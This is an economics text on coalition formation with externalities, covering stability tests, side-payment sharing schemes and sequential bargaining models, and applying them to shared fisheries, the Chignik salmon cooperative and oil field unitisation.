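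In one model, all the players begin in one negotiating room, and any group may walk out for good and bargain in a room of its own. Players in the same room can sign binding agreements, but groups in different rooms compete with each other. A group deciding whether to walk out considers the arrangement that will finally result, after any further walkouts. Two players always reach the highest total payoff in this model. With three or more players, every binding agreement falls short of it in some games, and this remains true after small changes in the payoffs.

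Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, give an example with three players who produce a public good. If all three cooperate, they earn 12 each. If one leaves and the other two stay together, the leaver earns 16 and the others earn 7 each. The remaining two stay together because they would earn only 6 each if all three were separate. Side payments can't prevent a player from leaving, because however the three divide their total of 36, at least one gets 12 or less and would earn more outside. When one leaves, the total falls to 30.

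The outcome depends largely on whether the firm that leaves can come back. The other two would offer it more than 16 to return, since the three together would gain 6 by reuniting. The 1997 model rules this out by making every departure final, so Ray and Vohra concede that their result does not completely refute Coase's argument.

The model also applies to identical firms that compete in quantities, a game with the same worths as the example lake. With five to eight firms, the outcome must fall short of the highest total, but an efficient agreement exists for every other number up to nine. A full agreement survives when all the partial agreements would collapse, because a firm that leaves then ends up in open competition. An extra firm can make a partial agreement viable and so undermine the full one.

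Coase's argument also leaves open which arrangement earns the most. As the second section showed, this need not be the grand coalition, even if every merger of two groups pays. Hafalir proposed a stronger condition, which resembles convexity:

$$V(S \cup T) + V(S \cap T) \ge V(S) + V(T).$$

In each term, the members of $S$ or $T$ outside the coalition form groups of their own ($S \setminus T$ and $T \setminus S$), and all other players stay in the same groups throughout. The condition ensures that the grand coalition earns the most and that a suitably defined core is non-empty. The made-up example in the second section, where a firm earns 10 when all are apart, a pair earns 21 and all three together earn 25, fails this condition. If $S$ contains firms 1 and 2 and $T$ contains firms 2 and 3, the left side is $25 + 10 = 35$ and the right side is $21 + 21 = 42$.

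Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, strengthen superadditivity. They require a merged group to earn at least as much as its two parts earn separately, even when the parts' worths come from different coalition structures. In the made-up example, one firm earns 10 when the others are apart, and the others earn 21 when they are together. The total of 31 is more than the 25 that all three earn together, so the example fails this test too. Every game that passes the test has an efficient grand coalition.

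For firms that share an input, the grand coalition is usually among the best arrangements because it can copy what separate groups would do. Ray and Vohra make an exception for benefits that no contract can reproduce, such as the creativity that rivalry brings out in research teams.

### Would a member gain by leaving?

A simpler test of a group's stability is whether any single firm would earn more by joining or leaving it. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced this test for cartels in 1983. They allow only one group, and every firm outside it acts alone. The group is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving while the rest stay together, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. It is stable if it meets both conditions.

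Internal stability depends on how the members share their profit. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, ask whether any way of sharing would work. Let $V(S)$ be the group's worth, and let $w_i(S)$ be what member $i$ would earn alone if it left and the others stayed together. The group's surplus is

$$\sigma(S) = V(S) - \sum_{i \in S} w_i(S).$$

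The group can divide its profit so that every member gets at least as much as that member would get by leaving if and only if the surplus is zero or more. Eyckmans and Finus call such a group potentially internally stable.

| Group | Worth | Members' earnings if they left | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences: A, B and C | 300 | 180 + 120 + 60 = 360 | −60 |
| Licences: A and B | 180 | 120 + 80 = 200 | −20 |
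| Licences: A and C | 180 | 120 + 40 = 160 | 20 |
| Licences: B and C | 120 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 0 |
| Lake, equal costs: all three | 36 | 3 × 16 = 48 | −12 |
| Lake, equal costs: any two | 16 | 2 × 9 = 18 | −2 |
| Lake, unequal costs: all three | 49 | 28.4 + 11.1 + 4 = 43.6 | 5.4 |

No group holds on the lake with equal costs, and more firms would not help. With $m$ firms outside, a group of $s$ members has enough to pay them only if

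$$s \le \left(\frac{m+3}{m+2}\right)^2.$$

The right-hand side is never more than 2.25, and it falls below 2 with even one outsider, so only a lake with two firms in total can support an agreement under this test. With unequal costs, however, a full agreement of three firms passes the test, as it survived optimistic expectations in the fourth section.

In the licence example, A and C can form a stable pair, since they need at least 160 between them and earn 180. B earns 120 outside and has no reason to join them. Total profit is already at its maximum of 300, so efficiency does not require everyone to join. B and C can also form a stable pair, but only barely, and A then earns 180 outside.

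Like the merged-outsiders expectation, the test assumes that the rest of the group stays together after a member leaves. But on the lake with equal costs, the two remaining firms would rather separate, as the fourth section showed. Three firms that can cancel their contract could therefore keep the full agreement, even though it fails the test.

### Paying each member enough to stay

Eyckmans and Finus turn the surplus into a rule for side payments. Each member receives what it would earn by leaving, plus a share of whatever remains:

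$$x_i(S) = w_i(S) + \lambda_i\,\sigma(S), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i = 1.$$

A and C split their surplus of 20 equally, so A ends up with 130 and pays 50 to C, which stays idle. On the lake with unequal costs, A does all the fishing and earns 49. It keeps 30.3 and pays 12.9 to B and 5.8 to C.

The choice of weights $\lambda_i$ does not affect which groups are stable. If the surplus is zero or more, no member gains by leaving, whatever its share of the surplus. An outsider with a positive weight wants to join only if the enlarged group would have a positive surplus, since it earns $w_i$ by staying out. The firms can therefore bargain over the weights without making the agreement unstable.

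A stable group always exists under the scheme. We can build one by starting with a single firm and adding outsiders that want to join, one at a time, until nobody else wants to join or all the firms are in. Whenever an outsider wants to join, the enlarged group has a positive surplus and is internally stable. The process may end with only the first firm, as it does on the lake with equal costs.

With positive externalities, the scheme also stabilises the group that gives insiders and outsiders the highest total profit among all groups whose surplus is not negative. If an outsider wanted to join this group, the enlarged group would have a positive surplus, so its members would earn more in total than before. The firms still outside would not lose, because the externalities are positive. Total profit across all firms would therefore rise, which contradicts the assumption that the original group's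 total was the highest.

Eyckmans and Finus compare their scheme with older rules in a four-player example. The grand coalition fails the test, but two of the four groups of three pass. Their scheme stabilises a group of three that brings total profit to 75.5 percent of the maximum. The Shapley value, applied within each group, stabilises no group. The best of the older rules, a bargaining rule with unequal weights, stabilises a pair that reaches 45.3 percent.

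Eyckmans and colleagues later gave a reason to choose equal weights. They showed that the equal split of the surplus is the only rule that satisfies three axioms: a group shares out its whole worth, adding two games together adds their payments, and a member's payment doesn't depend on its name.

The scheme can't create money, so keeping all three firms together would take an outside payment of 12 on the lake and 60 in the licence example. On the lake, a regulator who paid the 12 would raise the firms' total income from 27 to 36, a gain of only 9. In the licence example, the payment would gain nothing, because a pair already reaches 300.

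The scheme also protects only against firms that leave one at a time. In the first section, raising the worth of every pair by 20 left the core empty, so some pair gains by leaving however the firms divide the total. But the three firms still earn only 240 in total on their own, which leaves a surplus of 60, so the full agreement counts as stable under the scheme.

The scheme also does not determine which firm stays out. A would rather earn 180 outside a partnership of B and C than 130 inside one with C, and B would rather earn 120 outside than 80 inside. Each would therefore prefer that the other pay C.

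### Groups that form one after another

The order of moves can determine who stays out. In Bloch (1996), *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, one player proposes a group that includes itself, and the other proposed members answer in turn. If all accept, the group forms, no one can leave or join it later, and the next remaining player makes a proposal. If someone refuses, that player makes the next proposal. A fixed rule determines how each group's members share its profit.

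Take six firms on the example lake, where each of $k$ groups earns $144/(k+1)^2$ and members share equally. We can find the outcome by working backwards from later stages:

1. Suppose two firms have already chosen to fish alone and four remain. If the four form a group, there are three groups on the lake, and each of the four gets 2.25. If they all separate, each gets 2.94, so they separate.
2. Suppose one firm is out and five remain. Together they earn 16, or 3.2 each. If one of them goes alone, the other four will separate, and it will get only 2.94. So the five stay together.
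3. At the start, all six could cooperate and get 6 each. But the first firm knows that the other five will stay together without it. It goes alone and earns 16.

Groups of other sizes yield less at each step. The six firms earn 32 in total, compared with 36 under a full agreement and 17.6 if they all fished separately.

The first firm can't do better by proposing a full agreement and keeping more than 16 for itself. Under Bloch's rules, the division is fixed. Ray and Vohra let the proposer choose the division, but the result is the same, because any firm that refuses becomes the next proposer and can then go alone and earn 16. The first firm would therefore have to offer each of the others almost 16, which adds up to far more than 36.

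In Ray and Vohra's procedure, profit loses a little value with each round of delay, so the proposer of a group gets slightly more than the other members. If a unit of profit received one round later is worth 0.95 today, the proposer in the group of five gets 3.33 and the others get 3.17 each. The shares get closer to equal as the firms become more patient. Bloch had to assume equal shares in the cartel, but here they follow from the bargaining.

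For any number $n$ of firms in this cartel or on this lake, they prove that the number that stay out is the smallest $L$ for which

$$n - L < (L+2)^2 + 1.$$

All the firms join when there are four or fewer. One stays out when there are five to ten, and two stay out when there are eleven to eighteen. Bloch explains this pattern by the size of the smallest cartel that is profitable for its members, which is always at least four fifths of the industry. Firms stay out as long as enough others remain to form such a cartel.

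A firm that refuses an offer has a lot of power if it can make the next proposal. In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, Montero (2021) instead chooses each new proposer at random. This favours proposers, but the full agreement on the six-firm lake still fails. If everyone expects the first proposer to go alone, a firm that refuses an offer can expect an average of 5.3. Patient firms would accept about that much, which would leave the proposer with 9.3 under a full agreement, less than the 16 it would get by going alone.

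Montero proves that the firms agree without delay if no merger of any number of groups loses money, but that the outcome can still be inefficient. Neither procedure is always more efficient than the other.

Another remedy is to let firms bid. The first firm goes alone to get 10 instead of 6, which costs the other five 14 in total. They would be willing to pay it to stay, but the procedures above don't let them do so before it leaves. Zhang and Xue (2012) replace the fixed order with a mechanism in which firms bid for the moves they want. They find that this makes an efficient outcome easier to reach, even though agreements remain irreversible.

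Players may also choose their partners first and leave the division to a rule such as the Shapley value. In *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, de Clippel and Serrano (2008) study this using the version of the previous section's public-good game in which every player can free-ride. A player who stays out while the other two cooperate gets 9, more than anyone's share under a full agreement. If the players announce their groups in turn, the first stays out, because the other two earn nothing unless they cooperate.

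The licence firms can reach either result under the same procedure, depending on which firm announces first. Suppose the average value divides the 300 from a full agreement, and each pair splits its gain equally. If B announces first, it stays out, because A and C will then form a pair and B will get 120 instead of 90. If C announces first, it proposes a full agreement and gets 65, because if C stayed out, A and B would separate and C would get 40. Total profit is 300 in both cases, but C's side payment is 50 in the first and 65 in the second.

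### Agreements that can be reopened

When groups are irreversible, firms forgo joint profit. On the six-firm lake, the outside firm earns 16 and the group of five earns 16 in total, and a full agreement would add 4. If the five can reopen their contract, they can offer the outsider 18 and share the other 18 among themselves. This agreement binds all six firms and makes each better off.

Ray and Vohra report a result by Kyle Hyndman and Ray that supports this. Suppose that firms can change a binding agreement only with the consent of those who signed it, and that the grand coalition can always give every firm at least as much as any other arrangement would. If the firms' strategies depend only on the current state of the negotiations, they eventually reach an efficient outcome. The firms on the lake meet the condition on the grand coalition. But they pass through inefficient arrangements on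 the way, and the first firm still gets five times as much as each of the others by leaving early.

Without externalities, renegotiation leads to efficiency even if strategies depend on the whole history of the talks, provided that the players have a little goodwill, meaning that each prefers to see others better off when this doesn't reduce its own payoff. Ray and Vohra cite laboratory experiments that support this assumption, by James Andreoni and John Miller, and by Gary Charness with Brit Grosskopf and with Matthew Rabin. Some people in these experiments even gave up money to reach a better total. But the experiments tested how individuals divide money, so they are weak evidence about firms deciding whether to join a group, especially when staying out is as profitable as it is on the lake.

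Agreements that expire cause a different problem. In the public-good example with payoffs of 12, 16, 7 and 6, suppose agreements last one period and the players value income one period later at a fraction $\delta$ of income now. A player that leaves gets 16, then 6 when the other two also separate, and then 12 again once all three have regrouped, while a player that stays gets 12 throughout. Leaving is unprofitable if $12 + 12\delta > 16 + 6\delta$, or $\delta > 2/3$, so patient players keep the full agreement. If the leaver gets 19 instead of 16, leaving is always profitable. The players then cycle through full agreement, one player leaving, and full separation, and earn an average of 9.67 instead of 12.

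Three firms on the example lake would do the same if their agreements lasted only a season. A firm that leaves earns 16 in the first season, while the other two are still bound to each other, and 9 in the next. Compared with staying, it gains 4 and then loses 3, so it leaves however patient it is. Total income would cycle through 36, 32 and 27, with an average of 31.7. The full agreement is stable only if the other two firms can cancel their contract as soon as the first one leaves.

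Payments between groups can help firms leave a bad arrangement. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, players 1 and 2 each earn 5 in a partnership, and player 3 gets nothing. Each player would earn 6 if all three were separate. But players 2 and 3 would then form a partnership worth 10 to each and leave player 1 with nothing, so player 1 refuses to release player 2. Player 1 agrees to the release if the other two can pay it more than the 5 per period it would lose.

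The same payments can also reward firms for doing harm. Ray and Vohra describe a game by Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel in which every partnership is bad. Suppose three firms earn 3 each when separate, while any two that merge earn 2 each and leave the third with nothing. Without payments between groups, the firms stay separate. With such payments, two firms have a reason to merge, accept the loss, and wait for the third to pay them to split up. Any two of the three firms can then do the same again. The third firm can prevent this only if its payment also buys a promise not to merge again.

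## Fisheries and oil fields: side payments in practice

The profits in the licence and lake examples are invented. To test the model on a real resource, we would need to know what every group would earn under every grouping. Some of those groupings have never existed, so economists can only get the figures from a model of the resource. They have built many such models for fish stocks that cross national borders, where the players are mostly countries rather than firms.

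### Fish stocks that several countries share

Coalition games have become a prominent way to study fishing treaties, as Pintassilgo, Kronbak and Lindroos (2014) report in their survey *International Fisheries Agreements*. The lecture slides *Cooperative and coalition games* set out the simplest version. A stock of size $X$ grows by $rX(1 - X/K)$ a year, where $r$ is its growth rate when small and $K$ its size when nobody fishes. With total effort $E$, the fleets catch $qEX$. The stock settles at the size where growth replaces the catch, and the long-run catch is then

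$$qKE\left(1-\frac{qE}{r}\right).$$

This is the same kind of curve as the catch on the example lake, $24x - x^2$. More effort lowers the average catch because it leaves fewer fish in the water, so the lake can also represent the long-run average of a fishery whose stock changes. Pedro Pintassilgo and Marko Lindroos used this model in 2007 and found, as on the lake, that no agreement holds among three or more identical fleets.

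Countries differ in costs, however, and on the lake a moderate difference was enough to make a full agreement possible. In 2010 Pintassilgo, Lindroos, Michael Finus and Gordon Munro measured how much such differences help. They drew the countries' costs at random 50,000 times and counted how often an agreement earned enough to pay each member what it would get by leaving (the surplus test of the previous section).

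| Countries | Share of the highest profit lost without any agreement | Chance that a full agreement can hold | Part of the loss that stable agreements recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 77.7% | 87.2% |
| 4 | 33.6% | 34.5% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 39.9% | 10.3% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 58.8% | about 0 | 2.8% |

Agreements therefore recover least where there is most to gain. The results also depend heavily on how much costs vary between countries. Each country's cost is measured as a fraction of what a unit of effort would bring in from an unfished stock. If three countries all have a cost of 0.2, stable agreements recover nothing. If their costs range from 0.1 to 0.3, stable agreements recover 43.8 percent, and if they range from 0 to 0.4, 76.7 percent. The same spread helps more when costs are high, because a given cost difference matters more when margins are thin. Costs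 between 0 and 0.2 give 38.9 percent, while costs between 0.4 and 0.6 give 67.8 percent.

Studies of particular stocks are mostly as discouraging. In 2003 Pintassilgo applied a partition function to Atlantic bluefin tuna, with three players and a much more detailed biological model. He found that even a pair would break up, and that no sharing rule, and therefore no side payments, could hold all three together. The surplus of the three players is therefore negative.

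*A Coalition Game of the Baltic Sea Cod Fishery*, by Grønbæk, starts from a characteristic function for the main fishing parties and divides the gains by the Shapley value and by the nucleolus. Neither rule accounts for what a country could earn by leaving while the others keep cooperating, so she developed one that takes the stability of cooperation into account. Grønbæk Kronbak and Lindroos (2007) published the work as *Sharing rules and stability in coalition games with externalities*.

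The European Union's relative stability principle gives each member state a fixed percentage of the quota for each stock. *Atlantic Salmon Fishery in the Baltic Sea* (Kulmala, Levontin and colleagues, 2013) tested this rule in a partition function game with four unequal players. Cooperation under the fixed percentages was not stable, and in equilibrium every country fished for itself. Some other sharing schemes made partial cooperation stable. Moving fishing effort between the countries could have brought substantial gains without endangering the stock.

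Toumasatos and Steinshamn model the Northeast Atlantic mackerel fishery first with four players (the EU, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands) and then with five, because the United Kingdom left the EU. Each coalition chooses the fishing plan with the highest present value, given what the other coalitions do. Adding the fifth player raises the number of worths in a full partition function from 37 to 151. In any one year the countries are grouped in only one way, so their accounts can show at most five of the 151. The other worths depend on estimates of stock growth and fishing costs, and on the assumption that every coalition, including those that never formed, would respond in its own best interest. Pintassilgo's finding that no sharing rule would work for tuna is about worths calculated in this way.

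### The Chignik salmon cooperative

Observed payments are better evidence than calculated ones. In the early 2000s, fishermen in Alaska paid one another to stay ashore. About 100 people held permits to fish for sockeye salmon at Chignik, where the fish pass through a shallow lagoon on their way upriver. Knapp's *The Chignik Salmon Cooperative* describes how falling prices and catches in the 1990s made many permit holders interested in fishing as a group. During price strikes, a few boats had fished for the whole fleet, which showed how little effort the catch required.

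The permit holders first tried to negotiate a private contract but could not agree on how to share the profit. In 2001 the nine highest earners averaged $227,000 each, and the lowest forty-two averaged $50,000. The successful fishermen wanted shares based on past catches, while others wanted equal shares. An equal split of a common pool fails for the same reason in the lake example with unequal costs, where the firm with the lowest costs can earn more alone.

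To get around the dispute, the director of the permit holders' association suggested that the state set aside part of the catch for a cooperative that anyone could join. Its members would share the profit equally, and permit holders who didn't join would go on competing for the rest of the catch on separate days. Alaska's Board of Fisheries adopted the plan in January 2002 with a formula that depended on how many joined. A cooperative with 50 or fewer members would get nothing, one with 51 to 84 would get 0.9 percent of the catch per member, and one with 85 or more would get 1 percent per member.

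In the licence example, the supplier's rule determined whether a merger helped or harmed the firms outside it. The Chignik formula does both, depending on the size of the group. With exactly 100 permits, the shares would be:

| Members | Cooperative's share of the catch | Average share per independent boat |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 45.9% | 1.10% |
| 77 | 69.3% | 1.33% |
| 84 | 75.6% | 1.53% |
| 85 | 85% | 1.00% |

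Each independent benefits when another joins the cooperative, up to the 84th member. The 85th member raises the cooperative's share by 9.4 percentage points and cuts the independents' average share by a third. Actual shares roughly followed this pattern. The cooperative had 77 members in each of its first two years, and the independents averaged 1.40 and 1.28 percent. In 2004 it had 87 members, and the independents averaged 1.00 percent. The next year membership fell to 76.

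In 2002, 44 members applied to fish for the cooperative, and it hired 18 of them. Those who fished all season received $47,000 on top of their share of the profit, and paid for their own crew and repairs. Every member, whether or not they fished, received a dividend, which was $28,000 in 2002, $27,850 in 2003 and $15,000 in 2004, when the run was weak. This arrangement is a version of the deal in which firm C hands over its licences and closes.

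Side payments let the cooperative's boats wait for low tide, when the salmon gathered in a channel, and take several thousand in one haul. In the competitive fishery, boats had crowded the lagoon and taken a few hundred fish at a time, because any fish they left would go to a rival. On days with similar catches, the cooperative used an average of 16 boats, compared with 46 boats in 1997 and 1998. In *Improving Efficiency by Assigning Harvest Rights to Fishery Cooperatives*, the economists Robert Deacon, Dominic Parker and Christopher Costello found that the cooperative used its most efficient members and fished closer to port than the independents. In *Reforming Fisheries* (2013), they later estimated that the arrangement raised the fishery's net income by at least 33 percent.

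How much the cooperative saved depends on how many boats would have fished without it, which nobody could observe. Knapp assumed 85, which put savings on insurance, fuel and repairs alone at 26 percent of the value of the catch in 2002, 20 percent in 2003 and 41 percent in 2004. But in 2006, after the cooperative had ended, only 48 permit holders went fishing, hardly more than the 41 boats that fished in 2002. Using 48 instead of 85 reduces the 2002 saving to about 4 percent. That is probably too low, since many owners faced large repair bills after leaving their boats idle for four years, so the true figure for 2002 could be anywhere between 4 and 26 percent.

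Most permit holders had a clear financial reason to join. About 15 of them would probably not have fished, and they received a combined $420,000 from the dividend in 2002, or 9 percent of the value of the catch. Another 36 or so would have been lucky to break even. On Knapp's cost figures, an independent with an average catch in 2002 would have kept roughly $11,000 to $26,000 after paying for crew, fuel, insurance and repairs, depending on the price of fish. That is less than an idle member received, so staying out made sense mainly for those with above-average catches or lower costs.

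These people had the strongest objections. One permit holder called the cooperative "something of a welfare program" for people who had not been fishing. The Board concluded that the independents had not lost as a group in 2002, because their average share was at least as large as their past catches. But some of them had traditionally fished outside the lagoon, and the short openings left them little time to search there. A breakdown on one of the few fishing days could now ruin a season. Deacon and colleagues also conclude that the cooperative put some independents at a disadvantage, which led them to oppose it in court. A merger can thus help some outsiders and harm others in the same season, which a partition function that treats all outsiders alike would not show.

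In March 2005 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the cooperative. Alaska's permit law requires permit holders to operate their own boats, and the court objected to the side payment itself because the scheme benefited "people who are not actually fishing". The Board responded by requiring every member to be aboard a cooperative boat for at least ten deliveries. The court allowed a fourth season while it considered the new rule, then rejected it in February 2006. The legislature could have authorised the cooperative, but did not. A large majority of members wanted to keep their contract, but it was binding only as far as the law allowed.

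### Oil fields and the value of a lease

A more common example of a shared resource is an oil reservoir that lies under several firms' leases. In the United States a firm owns only the oil it brings to the surface, so each has a reason to drill quickly and drain oil from under its neighbours' leases. Rapid pumping lowers the underground pressure and traps some of the oil permanently. The remedy is unitisation, in which one firm operates the whole field and all the firms, including those that stop producing, share the net revenue by a fixed formula.

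Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, collect estimates of the gains from unitisation. The trade journal *Oil Weekly* estimated in the 1940s that early unitisation could multiply recovery two to five times in fields where dissolved gas drives the oil. A 1957 estimate put recovery at 44 percent of the oil with a full agreement and 39 percent with a partial one. On the Slaughter field in Texas, attempts at a full agreement failed, and the firms ended up with 28 separate units. To stop oil from moving between the units, they spent $156 million on 427 injection wells along the boundaries, which a single unit would not have needed.

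Yet in 1975 field-wide units produced only 20 percent of the oil in Texas. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, attribute this to private information about what each lease is worth. Past output is public, but the amount of oil left under a lease is a matter of judgement, and each firm knows its own part of the reservoir best. On the Prentice field in Texas, the engineers' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped to delay an agreement for nine years. The firms also have to get the formula right the first time, because once the unit starts, the oil flows differently and nobody can tell which lease a barrel would have come from.

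A firm that believes the public estimate undervalues its lease therefore prefers to wait, while one that knows its lease is overvalued is happy to sign. An extra payment could persuade the first firm to sign, but it would give every firm a reason to claim that its lease is better than it looks. The licence firms would face the same problem if each knew only its own margin. They earn a total of 240 separately and 300 together. If each overstated its margin by just over a quarter, their claims would add up to more than 300, and an agreement would appear to gain them nothing.

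Small firms with one very productive lease are the most likely to hold out. A firm with many leases on a field loses on its other leases whatever it gains by delaying on one. Small owners in Texas also held out because the regulator let them drill more densely than large owners, and they insisted on keeping this advantage inside the unit. As a field runs down, estimates of what the leases are worth converge and the firms finally agree, but by then most of the benefit is gone.

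*Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* reproduces these conditions in the laboratory and supports the view that imperfect information shapes the shares and undermines agreement. How firms bargain also matters for other oil contracts. *Relinquishing Riches* compares Texas leases awarded at auction during the fracking boom with leases that owners negotiated informally. The auctioned leases brought at least 55 percent more money up front and yielded 40 percent more oil and gas.

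The best evidence that information is the obstacle comes from agreements that firms make before they know much about their leases. On federal land, which covers much of Wyoming, firms typically unitise while they are still exploring. Nobody knows which lease is the good one, so they can simply share by acreage. Oklahoma and Texas, by contrast, allowed units only on developed fields.

| | Timing of the agreement | Consent needed | Oil from field-wide units, 1948 | 1975 |
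|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Usually before discovery | Majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After development | 63% of owners, by acreage | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After development | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

After adjusting for the size of the fields and how depleted they were, Libecap and Wiggins put the effect of federal policy in 1975 at 59 percentage points over Texas, and that of Oklahoma's rule at 14. The three states differ in many other ways, whose effects this comparison can't separate from those of policy. Federal rules also reward unitisation, for example by exempting units from a limit on how much land a firm may lease. But the same exemption applied to old federal fields whose owners had drilled before negotiating, and their talks dragged on or broke down much as in Texas. Wyoming's largest field, Salt Creek, was discovered in 1917, but its owners did not unitise it until 1939.

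Oklahoma law can force holdouts to join a unit. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, about half of the units went ahead without every owner's consent. The core assumes that any coalition may leave, so such a law changes the game by removing a minority owner's threat to stay out.

Libecap and Wiggins attribute the weak law in Texas to small producers who opposed unitisation in the legislature as well as in negotiations. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that patterns of land ownership in the two states also matter. Weaver (1986) notes that by 1985 Texas was the only oil and gas state without a unitisation statute, but had still achieved substantial unitisation.

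Even well-informed firms may have no plan that suits them all. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) shows that this can happen when a field contains both oil and gas. If some firms own mostly gas and others mostly oil, they must agree on the value of gas relative to oil, even though the gas may have no nearby market and may be more useful underground, where it keeps up the pressure. At Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, the firms divided costs and output in different proportions, and they quarrelled over how to run the field. A firm that pays a small share of a well's cost but gets a large share of its output will want more wells.

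In fields without this complication, each firm usually pays the same share of the costs as it receives of the output. Each then earns most when the field as a whole does, and the contract needs few other rules. *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States* describes more complex agreements, with separate shares for different areas or stages of production, and reports that firms often find them very costly to complete.

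State limits on production also reduced the gain from unitising. Texas set a target for the whole state, so if a new unit pumped more, other fields had to pump less. The owners of those fields objected, and regulators tended to limit the unit's increase. The value of a unitised field therefore depended on a production target it shared with every other field in Texas.

### Agreements between rivals

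Competition law is a further obstacle, because cartels also pay firms to stop producing. When A and B pay C to close its plant, the three still make 60 units in total and buyers lose nothing. But an authority that sees only the payment may not be able to distinguish this arrangement from a cartel. According to Libecap and Wiggins, antitrust law effectively made unitisation illegal in Texas until 1949.

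Before the cooperative formed, two processing companies, Norquest and Trident, each bought about half of the Chignik catch. The cooperative controlled nearly 70 percent of the salmon, so it could bargain as a single seller. It sold almost all of its fish to Norquest under contracts that fixed advance prices and a share of later revenue. Trident could not agree on prices with the cooperative, bought from the independents for two seasons, and then closed its plant. The cooperative also eliminated an estimated 130 to 150 crew jobs.

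A partition function for the permit holders leaves out these losses because the crews and processors are not players. These groups could still affect whether the agreement lasted. Trident campaigned against the cooperative and helped support the lawsuit that ended it.
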